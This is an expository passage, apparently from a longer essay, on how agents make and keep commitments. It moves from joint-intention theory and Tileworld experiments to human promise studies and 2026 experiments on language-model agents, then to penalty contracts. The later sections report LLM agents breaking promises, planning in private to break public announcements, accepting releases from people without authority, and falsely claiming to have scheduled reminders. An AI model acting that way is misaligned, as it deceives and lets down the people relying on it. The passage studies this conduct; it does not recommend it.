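In *Commitments and conventions*, Jennings defines a commitment as a pledge to do something, and a convention as a rule for when an agent should reassess the pledge and what it should then do. He rewrites Cohen and Levesque's theory as one possible convention, under which an agent should consider dropping a commitment if it believes it has achieved its goal, no longer believes it can, or no longer has the motivation behind the goal. A designer could keep the same commitment but use a different convention, such as one that also lets an agent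 drop a commitment when it conflicts with a better alternative.

Under the conventions in Jennings's model of joint responsibility, a group also reviews its plan if the plan won't produce the desired result, if the group can't carry it out, or if someone hasn't carried it out properly. The group can therefore abandon a plan without abandoning the goal. He reports that agents using this model coordinated well when managing electricity transportation, even in unpredictable conditions.

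### The duty to tell the others

*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) uses two drivers to show why a group needs more than individual intentions. Driver A leads driver B until B knows the way home. Each intends to do their part as long as the other does, and both know this. But if A realises that he doesn't know where B lives, he has to give up the intention to lead, and nothing in the arrangement stops him from speeding away. The arrangement can also fail when neither driver has given up. If B pulls over with engine trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way and drive on.

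Levesque and colleagues define a joint commitment that avoids these problems. It depends on mutual belief, which means that each driver believes something, believes that the other believes it, and so on without end. Until the drivers mutually believe that they have reached the goal, that they never will, or that the reason for it has lapsed, each must be in one of three states:

- still having the goal;
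- believing that they have achieved it, and wanting both of them to know this;
- believing that it is impossible, and wanting both of them to know this.

If B works out the way home, he can stop following A, but he must signal first. And A can't drive off merely because he suspects that B has stopped following. Carrying on may waste some of A's effort, but Levesque and colleagues argue that it is still rational. B has committed to telling him if the effort becomes pointless, and a group whose members left at the first suspicion would fall apart.

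Under this definition, a driver who privately decides that the reason for the trip has lapsed must keep the goal and carry on until both of them know, because none of the three states covers someone who drops it for that reason. In a later version by Cohen and Levesque, which Jennings describes, an agent in this position may drop the goal at once but must then try to let the whole team know.

Even if a helper's only duty is to report a loss of motivation, the initiator can learn something from the helper's silence. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that the helper's motivation has an 82% chance of lasting ten days. Without a duty to report, the initiator learns nothing from silence on the tenth day, and the chance that the helper is still willing remains 82%. If the helper would have reported a loss of motivation nine times out of ten, silence raises that chance to 98%. The duty lets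 the initiator find out about most lapses while there may still be time to ask someone else, but it doesn't make the helper any more likely to stay motivated.

This theory is least useful to an initiator when agents distrust each other. Levesque and colleagues accept that if one agent is suspicious of another's goals, they have no joint commitment, even if the other agent thinks they do. They compare this to an international treaty between suspicious states. So if agent 1 doubts that agent 4 intends to lift the box, the two have no joint commitment, and the theory gives agent 4 no duty to report a change of mind. Under Singh's account, agent 4 would still be committed to agent 1 to lift the box.

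Singh also objects that agents generally can't create mutual belief by exchanging messages when they don't know how long delivery will take. If agent 4 writes that its arm has broken, it doesn't know whether the message reached agent 1. Agent 1 can reply, but then agent 1 doesn't know whether the reply arrived, and so on. Levesque and colleagues assume for simplicity that agents can always achieve the mutual belief they need. Singh thinks designers should model the social commitment directly, so that agent 4's obligation doesn't depend on an endless series of beliefs.

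### How little a partner may be able to count on

A rule that lets a helper leave whenever its reason for helping lapses guarantees its partner very little. Suppose agent 4 has made no promise, but there is an 82% chance that it will still be motivated to lift the box in ten days and so will lift it. If it now makes a promise that it may drop when its motivation lapses, the chance that it will lift the box is still 82%. Griffiths's convention about withdrawing is open to this objection.

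Durfee and Singh point out that agents that drop commitments too readily make those commitments useless as predictions. They note that the logical theories usually let an agent leave a shared goal if its own part has become impossible, the goal is no longer worth pursuing, or another agent has left. They question whether an agent should be able to abandon its partners because it has found a slightly more desirable goal. Adding conditions to the promise doesn't solve this, since an agent could promise to help only if nothing better comes up.

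Even impossibility is hard to use as grounds for dropping a commitment, because nearly every action may have some chance of making the promised result impossible. If an agent had to avoid all such risks, it might be unable to do anything, but letting it take any risk it liked could give it an excuse for not helping.

A promise that lets the helper withdraw still has some value. Jennings points out that an agent that pledges to do something also sets aside the time and other resources it needs, and avoids conflicting commitments. If agent 4 hadn't promised to help with the lift, it might be at the other end of the building at noon, even if it cared about tidiness as much as before. The 82% chance assumes it would be free anyway. If it had only a 70% chance of being free without the promise, independently of its motivation, agent 1's chance of getting help would be 57%. By keeping itself free,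 agent 4 raises that chance by 25 percentage points, even though it can withdraw if it loses interest.

### Bold and cautious agents

A designer could give a partner more certainty by making agents reluctant to reconsider, but this may make the agents worse at reaching their own goals. Reconsidering has drawbacks too, because the longer an agent deliberates, the more likely the world is to change and undermine its assumptions (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988).

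*Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) presents a simulation for studying this trade-off. Researchers can adjust both the simulated robot and its changing, unpredictable environment. Pollack and Ringuette expected the best way of reasoning to depend heavily on the environment.

In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested how often an agent should reconsider its plans. They used a simplified Tileworld, a grid where an agent scores points by reaching holes that appear and disappear. A bold agent finishes its current plan before reconsidering, while a cautious agent reconsiders at every opportunity. They varied how fast the world changed and compared each agent's score with the points available. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents wasted time on checks that rarely altered their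 plans. Cautious agents did better when the world changed quickly, because they stopped pursuing holes that had disappeared. Performance also depended on how much information the agents had and how reliably their actions worked.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Every hole is ten steps away and worth ten points, and each step takes one unit of time. A bold agent checks the world once before setting off, while a cautious agent checks before every step and heads for a new hole if its target has gone.

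| Rate at which holes disappear, per unit of time | Time per check | Bold agent, points per unit of time | Cautious agent, points per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.43 |

When checks are quick, the cautious agent starts to outperform the bold one as the world changes faster. In the last row, each check takes half as long as a step, which slows the cautious agent so much that many holes disappear before it reaches them.

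Later experiments on an enhanced Tileworld replicated and extended Kinny and Georgeff's results. They showed that the value of filtering, in which an agent ignores options that don't fit its existing plans, also depended on the environment. Other researchers replaced the choice between bold and cautious agents with the ideal of an agent that deliberates if and only if doing so would change its intentions. An agent can't know in advance whether deliberating would change its intentions, so it needs a quick test that is usually right.

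All these comparisons score an agent by how well it does for itself, but a partner would score it differently. Suppose agent 4 has ten steps to walk to the large box and a 5% chance at each step of noticing a slightly better job. If it is cautious and takes any better job, it has only a 60% chance of reaching the box. If the better job is worth one extra point to agent 4, and agent 1 loses 40 points when agent 4 doesn't arrive, as in the earlier illustration, then agent 4 gains 0.4 points on average while agent 1 loses 16. A bold agent 4 wouldn't look for other jobs on the way, so it would reach the box.

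But agent 1 wouldn't want agent 4 to be bold about everything. If agent 4's power is running low, agent 1 would like it to notice early and say so, rather than keep walking towards the box until the power runs out. The best partner for agent 1 would often check whether it can still help, but would rarely reconsider whether it wants to. This is close to single-minded commitment, with an added duty to report problems.

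Under Singh's distinction, agent 4 can also drop its intention without breaking its commitment. For example, if it urgently needs to recharge, it can delegate its end of the box to agent 2. Agent 1 trusts agent 2 slightly less than agent 4, but would probably prefer agent 2's help to none.

Another approach, from Durfee and Singh, lets an agent respond to what it learns about its own rewards while still holding it to its promise. In their example, the robot's switch is in a place where a crowd may gather. At each step, there is a 10% chance that being there will become much less rewarding for the robot. The robot can then change its behaviour, but only in ways already included in a policy that would open the gate with the promised probability. One of their algorithms works out the best response to every such change before the robot promises anything, so the robot never gains by breaking its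 promise later.

The human can then use the probability to plan. If the robot promises an analysis within two minutes with 95% probability, it may be worth waiting for, but if the robot promises one within a minute with 50% probability, the human may start the work herself as a backup. To make promises like these, a helper needs a model of how its own rewards might change. Griffiths's agents don't have one, so agent 4 can tell agent 1 that it is willing to lift the box today, but not how likely it is to be willing in ten days.

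## Evidence from people and language-model agents

Agent 4 can't forecast its own willingness, but an initiator that knew how often similar promises are kept after delays of different lengths could estimate it. An experiment could measure this by varying only the delay. Economists have run such experiments with people. Researchers have also tested language-model agents (programs that use a large language model to decide what to say and do), but mostly to see whether they keep promises at all.

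### Promises after three weeks

Ederer and Schneider (2022), in *Trust and Promises over Time*, tested whether promises become less effective over 21 days. They recruited 707 students in Zurich and at Yale to play a single game in pairs. One player, the initiator, can take a safe option that pays both players $15, or can rely on the other player, the helper. The helper can then keep $42 and leave the initiator nothing, or take $30 and roll a virtual die that gives the initiator $36 five times out of six. Rolling therefore costs the helper $12 and gives the initiator $30 on average. An initiator who only wants to maximise expected earnings should rely on the helper if the chance of a roll is above one half.

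Each helper chose ten times without knowing whether the initiator had relied on them, and a computer picked one of the ten choices to count. In half of the treatments, the helper could first send the initiator a message in their own words. Some helpers made their choices before leaving the laboratory, some within the next 24 hours, and some in a 24-hour window 21 days later. All the players knew the timing in advance and waited three weeks for their winnings.

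Helpers chose to roll 35 to 38% of the time when they couldn't send a message and 54 to 57% of the time when they could. Relying on a helper was therefore worth about $11 on average without messages and $16 to $17 with them, while the safe option paid $15.

The delay made almost no difference. When helpers could send messages, the estimated fall after 21 days was about 0.3 rolls out of ten. A rough calculation from the p-value that Ederer and Schneider report gives a 95% interval from a fall of 1.5 rolls to a rise of 0.8, which is imprecise but still counts against rapid fading. In the earlier comparison between asking early and asking late, motivations lapsed at a rate of 0.02 a day. If time alone had that effect on these helpers, about a third of them would have lost interest by day 21, and the average would have dropped from 5.7 rolls to about 3.8, a bigger fall than the interval allows.

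Between 66 and 75% of the helpers who could send a message explicitly promised to roll, with no clear difference between the delays. Those who promised rolled 6.2 times out of ten on average and took the selfish option the rest of the time, while those who didn't promise rolled 4.2 times out of ten. Part of this gap may exist because trustworthy people are more willing to promise. Much of the unreliability was present from the start, since helpers who could send messages and chose on the same day failed to roll 43% of the time.

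Helpers got no reminder of what they had written. After they chose, Ederer and Schneider asked them to reproduce their messages, and about 90% of the three-week group correctly recalled whether they had made a promise. Initiators relied on helpers about as often regardless of the delay, which suggests they expected promises to last.

These results weaken Griffiths's argument if he means that a long delay is risky in itself. But his premise is that a delay gives motivations time to change, and the experiment gave them few ways to change. The payoffs stayed fixed, so helping never became less worthwhile and no better opportunity came up. The $30 and the $42 would arrive at the same time, so impatience couldn't reverse the helper's preference. The helper also received no benefit before having to act. The experiment therefore excluded all four reasons given earlier for a sincere helper to lose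 its motivation. It could still have shown that people forget their promises or feel less bound by them, but it found little sign of either over three weeks.

Ederer and Schneider had reasons to expect promises to lose some force over time. They cite Parfit's idea that obligations weaken with time, though the three weeks in their experiment are much shorter than the decades in his Russian example. They also cite a study in which people who had let a partner down rated the unkindness of their own behaviour at 9.6 out of 10 immediately afterwards, but at 6 after 43 days. People may judge a broken promise less harshly as time passes without becoming more likely to break one.

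Part of a promise's effect could also fade too quickly for this experiment to detect. Ederer and Schneider cite Bhattacharya, Nielsen and Sengupta, who found some evidence that people cooperate most immediately after communicating, although their experiment covered only about four minutes. Even the helpers who made their choice in the laboratory did so only after answering questions about money and filling in several questionnaires. If a promise's effect drops within minutes and then levels off, all three groups would have chosen after the drop.

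### Pledges outside the laboratory

People often break pledges when they have other things going on in their lives. Ederer and Schneider cite a study by Meyer and Tripodi in which almost everyone who pledged to give blood reneged. In another study, the Danish Refugee Council asked for donations by phone, and people who chose to pay later were less likely to follow through.

These settings are closer to Griffiths's than the laboratory game is, because a donor's circumstances and opportunities can change after the call. But none of the studies varied the delay, so they can't show that it caused the failures. Someone who never intended to donate may say "later" because it is easier than saying no, and a shorter delay wouldn't have led that person to donate.

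Follow-through can also be low because people change their minds, or because they still intend to act but never do. A researcher could separate these causes by asking people about their intentions again shortly before the deadline. Suppose 100 people pledge and 40 act. If only 45 still intended to act the day before, most of the 60 who didn't act had changed their minds. If 95 still intended to, most of the 60 didn't act on an intention they still had. An initiator could address the first problem by asking for pledges later, while the second may need only a reminder.

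### Non-binding promises in a board game

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) built a game, CT-Bench, in which language-model agents promise to help each other with later moves. Two agents start in one corner of a four-by-four board and try to reach the opposite corner. To step onto a square, an agent must give up a chip of the same colour. One agent starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue, and each also has two green chips because the start and goal squares are green. An agent that reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left, and one that doesn't scores nothing.

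Wyse and colleagues used 80 boards. On 20 of them, each agent could reach the goal alone, and on another 20, each needed exactly two chips from the other. On the remaining 40, the red agent could reach the goal alone but the blue agent needed help.

In the version designed to study commitment, agents agree to pay for a set number of each other's later moves, and they can't trade chips directly. For example, the red agent might promise to pay for two of its partner's moves onto red squares in return for two payments on blue squares. Nothing enforces the agreement. When the partner tries to make one of these moves, the program prompts the agent that made the promise to choose whether to pay.

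On a board where the agents need each other, both score 70 if they take the shortest route and each pays for two of the other's moves. If one agent accepts both payments and then refuses to pay in return, it scores 80, and its partner may be stuck and score nothing. The agent that is helped first therefore has an incentive not to help in return, like the helper in the earlier example that benefited before it had to help.

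Each of six models played against a copy of itself. On average, agents failed to make 32% of the promised payments when they were due, but the rate varied widely between models.

| Model | Promised payments not made | Joint reward without a contract | Joint reward with a contract enforced by program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 1% | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| LLaMA Maverick | 13% | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 0.72 | 0.88 |
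| Qwen-3-235B | 39% | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| LLaMA Scout | 53% | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 94% | 0.52 | 0.82 |

Joint reward is the two agents' combined score as a share of the maximum possible. (The plain average of the six failure rates is 37%. The published figure of 32% is probably lower because some models contributed more promises or boards to it than others.)

The failure rate includes cases where the agent no longer had the right chip, so it doesn't measure only changes of motivation. An agent with 14 chips of its own colour shouldn't run out of them on a short route, even if it pays for several of its partner's moves. Shortages are more likely when an agent wanders or promises chips of a colour it has few or none of. In those cases, the agent may have planned badly but remained willing to pay.

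The instructions also affected the result. Wyse and colleagues told every agent that it was selfish and should cooperate only if it would strictly benefit. An agent that refused to pay after securing its own route was following these instructions, so its behaviour doesn't show how it would treat a promise without them. Forgetting probably explains few of the failures, because the program listed the agent's past agreements whenever a payment was due.

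Keeping promises wasn't enough for a pair to do well. GPT-4.1 broke fewer than half as many of its promises as LLaMA Scout but earned a lower joint reward. One reason may be that GPT-4.1 made fewer deals. In the version with direct trading, it traded less than half as much as Scout.

A model's reliability also depended on its partner, which a single trust score would not show. Wyse and colleagues paired GPT-4.1 with Haiku 4.5 and Qwen-3-30B, without contracts, on boards where each agent needed the other. GPT-4.1 kept 78% of its promises to Haiku when it moved first and 70% when it moved second. With Qwen, it kept 79% when it moved second but only 27% (6 out of 22) when it moved first. In that last pairing, Qwen kept none of its 31 promises, so GPT-4.1 may have been responding to Qwen's broken promises.

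Each game was independent, so agents had no reputation to protect in later games. By the time the study appeared, all six models were also less capable than the best available. Wyse and colleagues showed that some agents break many promises within a few turns, but they didn't vary the wait between promising and paying, so their results don't show whether a longer wait would lead agents to break more.

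### What contracts changed

Wyse and colleagues also let agents negotiate a contract before the game began. In the most successful type, the agents discussed which squares each would pay for, and another language model turned their agreement into a structured list that both had to approve. A program then made the payments automatically. An agent scored zero for the game if it had promised a chip it no longer had.

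Contracts raised average joint reward from 0.77 to 0.89. On boards where the agents needed each other, both reached the goal 79% of the time with a contract and 61% without one. Qwen-3-30B, the model that broke the most promises, gained the most, while Haiku 4.5, which broke almost none, gained very little. LLaMA Scout doesn't fit this pattern, because it broke about half its promises but gained nothing from contracts.

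The contracts helped because agents had less need of non-binding promises and made 38% fewer of them. The contracts didn't make agents more willing to keep the promises they still made alongside a contract. Agents broke 29% of these, only slightly less than before, and Qwen-3-30B still broke 94%.

On boards where only the blue agent needed help, its average score rose by 68%. The red agent, which could have demanded more in return, had no significant gain.

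Contracts in ordinary language had the opposite effect. When agents kept their agreement as a conversation instead of a structured list, both reached the goal on only 46% of the boards where they needed each other, fewer than with no contract. Weak enforcement did not cause this result. A judge model read the conversation before each move and carried out the agreed payments, and Wyse and colleagues found only three errors among the 1,155 moves it approved.

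The agents instead relied too heavily on contracts that didn't cover everything they needed. Each agent needed two payments from its partner, four in total, but both types of contract covered only about 2.6 moves per game, so the agents had to arrange the rest as they went along. They accepted an average of 1.4 further deals per game with structured contracts, but only 0.7 with contracts in ordinary language. When agents with ordinary-language contracts declined to make a deal, they cited the existing contract 94% of the time. A commitment that covers only part of a plan can therefore leave the initiator worse off if it stops looking for the rest of the help it needs.

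### Planned lies and changes of mind

CT-Bench doesn't record whether an agent that failed to pay had ever intended to. This matters for deciding when to ask, because waiting can protect an initiator from a helper that will change its mind but not from one that is already lying.

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents write down a private plan, announce an action to the group and then choose what to do. They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick in six standard games, with groups of five agents playing ten rounds.

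How often a model departed from its announcement depended heavily on the game. In groups of identical models, GPT-5.2 did so 96.7% of the time in a game where diners split the bill equally and can order a cheap or an expensive meal, but only 15.3% of the time in a game where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort anyone makes. Claude Opus 4.6 never departed from its announcement in the effort game, but did so 61.9% of the time in a game where everyone loses unless somebody volunteers.

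When agents broke an announcement, their actions usually matched their private plan. In the games with the highest rates of deception, agents had written down over 90% of these departures before making the announcement, so asking them later wouldn't have helped.

GPT-5.2 behaved differently in the volunteering game, where it had planned to break only 4.5% of the announcements it broke. Usually it announced the action it had planned and then did something else. Each agent saw all the announcements before acting, so GPT-5.2 may have changed its plan after seeing others announce that they would volunteer. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to Griffiths's mechanism, in which new information after a promise makes keeping it less worthwhile. But the change happened within a single round, with hardly any delay.

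A written plan isn't conclusive evidence of what a model intended, since the model generates the plan as text in the same way as its other answers. The announcements were also weaker than promises of help, because an agent told the whole group what it would do when nobody had asked it to do anything. Some broken announcements left everyone better off. Agents running Llama 4 Maverick announced that they would order expensive meals and then ordered cheap ones, so they earned more as a group than the GPT-5.2 agents, which all ordered expensive meals.

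Repeated play made some agents break their announcements less often and others more often. In the dining game, Claude Opus 4.6 broke 100% of its announcements in the first round, 6% in the second, and between 12 and 28% in later rounds. In the volunteering game, GPT-5.2's rate rose from 10% to more than 30%. A trust score based on the first round would have been far too low for Claude in later rounds and too high for GPT-5.2. But the agents were learning from the results of earlier rounds, so these changes aren't evidence of how the passage of time affects a promise that hasn't yet been carried out.

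*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of single-round games, found that nine models departed from announced actions in 56.6% of cases. The researchers had assigned these announcements, so the models were breaking promises they hadn't chosen to make. In the written reasoning behind most of their departures, most models didn't acknowledge that they were breaking a promise. The study doesn't establish whether the models lied or changed their minds.

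### Promises that agents lose track of

An agent can also fail to act because it has lost track of a promise. Language models work from the text they are given, and the promise may be buried under later messages or missing from that text. Even when the promise is still there, the agent must recognize when to act on it. For this reason, *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) treats keeping an intention and acting on it at the right moment as separate tasks.

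*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tested this with a simulated week of everyday activities. At each of 80 steps, an agent had to continue its current activity and decide whether any earlier task was now due, such as taking medication at nine in the evening or booking an appointment once a slot appeared. Some tasks changed during the week, and some cues appeared only if the agent checked a source such as its email.

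The best result was 65.1% on a score that falls when an agent misses a task or acts at the wrong time. Regular prompts to check for new information helped agents find some tasks but also led them to do things that weren't due. The best set-up completed only 15.8% of the tasks that depended on checking a source other than the clock. The agents had no competing interests that would draw them away from these tasks. An initiator that saw only the missed tasks could easily mistake poor timing for a loss of motivation.

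One experiment with language-model agents does vary the delay. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) simulated a workplace chat where an assistant promises a colleague to do something once a condition holds, such as booking a room when an agenda is final. After some unrelated messages, the chat shows an automated notice that the condition holds. Wei and colleagues inserted either one or twenty steps of other activity between the point where someone might cancel the promise and this notice.

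The percentages measure how often three models failed to act when nobody had cancelled the promise and the assistant had no instructions about cancellations. The design provides 18 runs for each percentage, so the underlying counts are small.

| Model | After one step | After twenty steps |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61% (11 runs) | 67% (12 runs) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 22% (4 runs) | 39% (7 runs) |
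| gpt-6-luna | 44% (8 runs) | 28% (5 runs) |

Two models did worse after the longer gap and one did better, but the differences are one to three runs, which chance could easily explain. Some of the failures also come from a flaw in one of the six tasks, which required the assistant to post an announcement but didn't supply the text. Several models sensibly asked for the text and never received it. The strongest model tested, gpt-6.1-sol, failed only on this task and kept every other promise that nobody had cancelled.

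The experiment also measures delay in messages, whereas the human study measured it in days. Messages may be the more relevant measure for a language-model agent. Three weeks with no new messages needn't change the text the agent works from, while an hour of busy conversation could bury a promise under new messages. To estimate the risk, an initiator would need to know both the execution date and how much the helper will read and do before then.

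A longer delay also gives other people more opportunities to interfere. When a colleague with no authority over the promise told the assistant not to bother, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 89% of runs and gpt-6.1-sol in 83%. On Singh's account of commitments, the assistants still owed what they had promised, because the colleague couldn't release them. They failed by accepting the release anyway, rather than by forgetting the promise or finding something better to do.

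Smaller models often made the opposite mistake and did the job after the person who wanted it had cancelled. Qwen3.5-9B did so in 69% of runs after a direct cancellation. It typically acknowledged the message and then acted anyway a few turns later. Wei and colleagues traced this to a failure to keep track of the promise's status. When they let the model keep its own written record of each promise, the rate at which it carried out cancelled promises fell from 67% to 6%. (These two figures also include indirect cancellations and cancellations by an authorised colleague.)

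### Promises that an agent was never able to keep

Some promises fail because the agent won't be running when the time comes. A chatbot that offers to remind someone tomorrow usually can't do so unless it has a tool to schedule the reminder, because it runs only when the user writes to it. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) call such an offer an empty commitment. They distinguish it from a broken promise because the agent's set-up makes it impossible to keep from the moment it is made.

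In one study, models received 293 requests for reminders, callbacks and other later help. When the models had no tools and no information about when they would run, four small open models failed in 45.9% of their replies. These failures included false claims to have set something up and promises with no mechanism to carry them out. The frontier model GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4% of its replies. Its rate was lower mostly because it admitted that it couldn't help or asked a question instead of promising.

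A suitable tool didn't fully solve the problem, because every model sometimes promised to do something later without using the tool that would have made it happen. Tang and colleagues could identify these cases from a single reply, without waiting to see whether the help arrived.

An agent with no means of acting later may be completely reliable on tasks it can finish in its current reply and completely unreliable on anything due after that, whether in five minutes or three weeks. A daily lapse rate can't represent this abrupt change. Asking at execution time would solve the problem, because the initiator's request would itself start the agent running. An initiator that wants to ask earlier should check whether the agent has scheduled the work, since the agent's record on immediate tasks doesn't show this.

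### If a different model has to keep the promise

The company or person operating an agent could replace its language model after a plan is adopted but before it is carried out. The agent might retain its name, messages and list of promises, but a different model would decide whether to keep those promises. Wyse and colleagues point out that people can create and shut down AI agents at will, so these agents may lack the stable reputation that supports long-term cooperation. None of these experiments replaced a model between an agent's promise and the time to keep it, so there is no measurement of how often this would cause cooperation to fail.

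The differences between models in CT-Bench suggest that the effect could be large. When Haiku 4.5 played second to GPT-4.1, it kept all 41 of its promises. Qwen-3-30B kept none of its 31 in the same position. An initiator using the Bayesian estimate described earlier would score Haiku at 42/43, or 0.98. If the operator then switched the agent to Qwen and Qwen broke every promise, the score would still be 0.5 after 41 failures in a row. The initiator would do better to start a new record when the model changes, but it can do that only if the operator tells it.

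A model's goals might also drift during a long task, even if no one replaces the model. That would be closer to the change of motivation that Griffiths describes, but it needs a different test from any of these. An agent would have to make a sincere promise, work on other tasks for varying lengths of time, and then decide whether to keep the promise while it was still plainly visible. Shi and colleagues recorded agents' plans but had them act in the same round. Wei and colleagues varied the gap between promise and action, but their agents had nothing to gain by breaking a promise.

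## Ways to make commitments hold or their failure less costly

The argument against early commitments from distrusted agents assumed that a helper can break a promise without penalty, leaving the initiator to bear the whole loss. A penalty for reneging changes the conclusion. In the earlier illustration, the finished plan was worth 100 to the initiator, a helper's failure meant a loss of 40, making a request used up 5, and somebody agreed to an early request 90% of the time. Suppose the initiator's trust in a helper is only 0.3 and the request is made ten days ahead, when the helper's motivation has an 82% chance of lasting. The helper will deliver about 25% of the time, and the early request loses the initiator about 10 on average. If the helper must give the initiator 40 in compensation whenever it fails, the same request gains about 17 on average, even if the penalty makes the helper no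 more reliable. A penalty of 140 also covers the value of the lost plan, so the request gains 85 on average however reliable the helper is.

A distrusted agent's promise can therefore be valuable if the initiator can count on the payment. But a helper that knows it will probably fail would expect to pay about 106 under the larger penalty, so it would refuse unless the initiator offered a very large fee. The larger penalty thus discourages helpers that never meant to come, but it also means the 90% chance of agreement is too high.

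### Contracts with a price for leaving

Automated negotiation systems traditionally made contracts between self-interested agents binding, like the contracts in CT-Bench that a program carried out automatically. *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) instead proposes leveled commitment contracts, which state the work, the price and a penalty for each side. Either side can leave at any time, without giving a reason, by paying its penalty to the other. The larger the penalty, the stronger the commitment, from none at zero to effectively binding when the penalty is very large.

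Suppose a helper is due 10 for its work and is then offered 18 for another job that takes the same effort. If the penalty for leaving is 5, the helper would net 13 by switching, so it leaves, but a penalty of 9 would reduce that to 9, so it stays. It would need an offer above 15 to leave in the first case and above 19 in the second.

Whether the helper's leaving hurts the initiator depends on how much the help is worth to it. If the help is worth 14, the initiator gains 4 from the contract after paying the helper 10. When the helper leaves and pays a penalty of 5, the initiator is better off by 1 and the helper by 3. Any penalty between 4 and 8 would benefit both. But if the help is worth 30, the initiator gives up a gain of 20 for a penalty of 5, so it loses 15 while the helper gains 3. Sandholm and Lesser accept that leaving sometimes reduces the two sides' combined payoff.

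A penalty equal to the initiator's loss would prevent this. If the help is worth 30 and the penalty is 20, the helper leaves only for an offer above 30, which means the other job is worth more than the help. This works only if the initiator states its loss honestly, but it has a reason to exaggerate.

The option to leave can also make a deal possible when no binding contract would satisfy both sides. Suppose a helper has an 80% chance of getting an outside offer of 18 and will otherwise get only 2. Without a contract, it can expect 14.8 on average. The help is worth only 14 to the initiator, so the initiator can't pay enough to bind the helper. If the contract instead pays 10 and lets the helper leave for a penalty of 1, the helper can expect 15.6 and the initiator 1.6 rather than nothing. But the initiator gets the help only one time in five, so such a contract is a poor basis for a plan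 that can't do without it.

A contract can also allow for changing circumstances by listing them. Sandholm and Lesser give three reasons why such contingency contracts are hard to use. The agents may not know everything that could happen, the list grows very quickly if combinations of events matter, and one side may lie about events that only it can see.

Griffiths's conventions have the last problem, because they let a helper withdraw when its motivation fades, which only the helper can observe. A helper with a better offer could claim that it no longer cared about the goal. Under a leveled commitment contract, the initiator doesn't need to know whether the claim is true, because the helper pays the same penalty either way.

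Freedom to respond to new information doesn't always benefit two self-interested agents. Sandholm and Lesser illustrate this with a single prisoner's dilemma with the same basic payoffs as Smith and desJardins's experiments. Each player presses one of two buttons, to cooperate or to defect. If the buttons are labeled, both players defect, for a combined payoff of 2. If the buttons are unlabeled and the players press at random, their combined payoff averages 4.5.

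In a leveled commitment contract, each side may similarly wait for the other to leave first. Suppose both penalties are 5 and the helper, who has an outside offer of 18, must decide before the initiator. The helper thinks there is a 30% chance that the initiator will leave. If the helper leaves, it gets 13. If it stays and the initiator leaves, it collects the penalty and takes the other job, for a total of 23. If neither leaves, it gets 10. Staying is worth 13.9 on average, so the helper stays, although 70% of the time it will get 10 when it could have had 13. It would leave only for an offer above about 19.3, compared with 15 if it were sure the initiator would stay.

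Two sides that reason in this way may keep a contract that both would be better off ending. Sandholm and Lesser nevertheless prove that, in the settings they analyse, the option to leave can give both sides higher expected payoffs than binding contracts do. In *Algorithms for Optimizing Leveled Commitment Contracts*, Sandholm, Sikka and Norden (1999) call the higher offers that agents hold out for "inflated thresholds" and provide algorithms for using the contracts. The helper's reluctance to leave may even benefit an initiator that mainly wants its plan finished.

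### Choosing the penalty, and when it fails

Sandholm and Lesser analyse fixed penalties, but note that a penalty could also rise over time. This would suit an initiator that can easily replace a helper two weeks before the plan is carried out but not on the day. Suppose the penalty for leaving is 2 with two weeks' notice and 9 on the day. A helper due 10 for staying that gets an offer of 14 two weeks ahead leaves at once, because it would have 12 after the penalty. If the same offer arrives on the day, it stays, because leaving would bring it only 5. The rising penalty gives the helper a reason to leave early if it is going to leave at all, which is useful when the initiator can't rely on it to give notice as required.

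Agents could also set and reassess how firmly they commit and what sanction they face for leaving. *Reasoning About Commitments and Penalties for Coordination Between Autonomous Agents* (Excelente-Toledo, Bourne and Jennings, 2001) tests the hypothesis that agents benefit from doing this. In its framework, agents decide when and how to coordinate, when to respond to requests, and when to drop a contract for a better opportunity. The tests took place in a grid world with total, partial and loose commitments, and with sanctions that were fixed, partial or based on sunk cost.

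A sanction that covers what a partner has already spent rises as the partner does more of its work. In the earlier illustration, an initiator that had done 30 units of work alone would receive 30 if the helper then left, but almost nothing if the helper left on the first day. The sanction protects the initiator's investment but doesn't replace the gain the initiator expected from the finished plan.

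A penalty for leaving offsets a loss of motivation up to the size of the penalty. If helping is now worth 3 less to the helper than when it promised, a penalty of 5 will keep the helper from leaving. If helping is worth 8 less, the helper will leave, but the initiator will at least receive the 5. A penalty can also deter dishonesty, but only if the liar expects to incur it.

Penalties don't deter agents that have little to lose. A helper that has only 2 can lose at most 2, whatever the contract says, so it will leave for the offer of 18. An agent that is about to leave the system or can return under another name can also avoid the penalty. The initiator could require a deposit, held by a third party until the work is done. This makes the threat credible but excludes honest helpers that can't afford the deposit.

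For agents built to Griffiths's design, a designer would also have to set the penalty in something both agents can use, such as time or charging power, and find out how much each of them values it. Griffiths and Luck (2003) point out in *Coalition Formation through Motivation and Trust* that nobody can compare motivational value across agents, because each agent has its own desires. Agent 4, for example, couldn't compensate another agent with units of tidiness.

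### Social penalties in the SPIRE experiments

A team can also penalise broken commitments by giving the member responsible worse work in future. Researchers at Harvard and their collaborators studied this with a simulation called SPIRE (SharedPlans Intention Reconciliation Experiments), in which agents that have accepted tasks for their team then receive better offers from outside.

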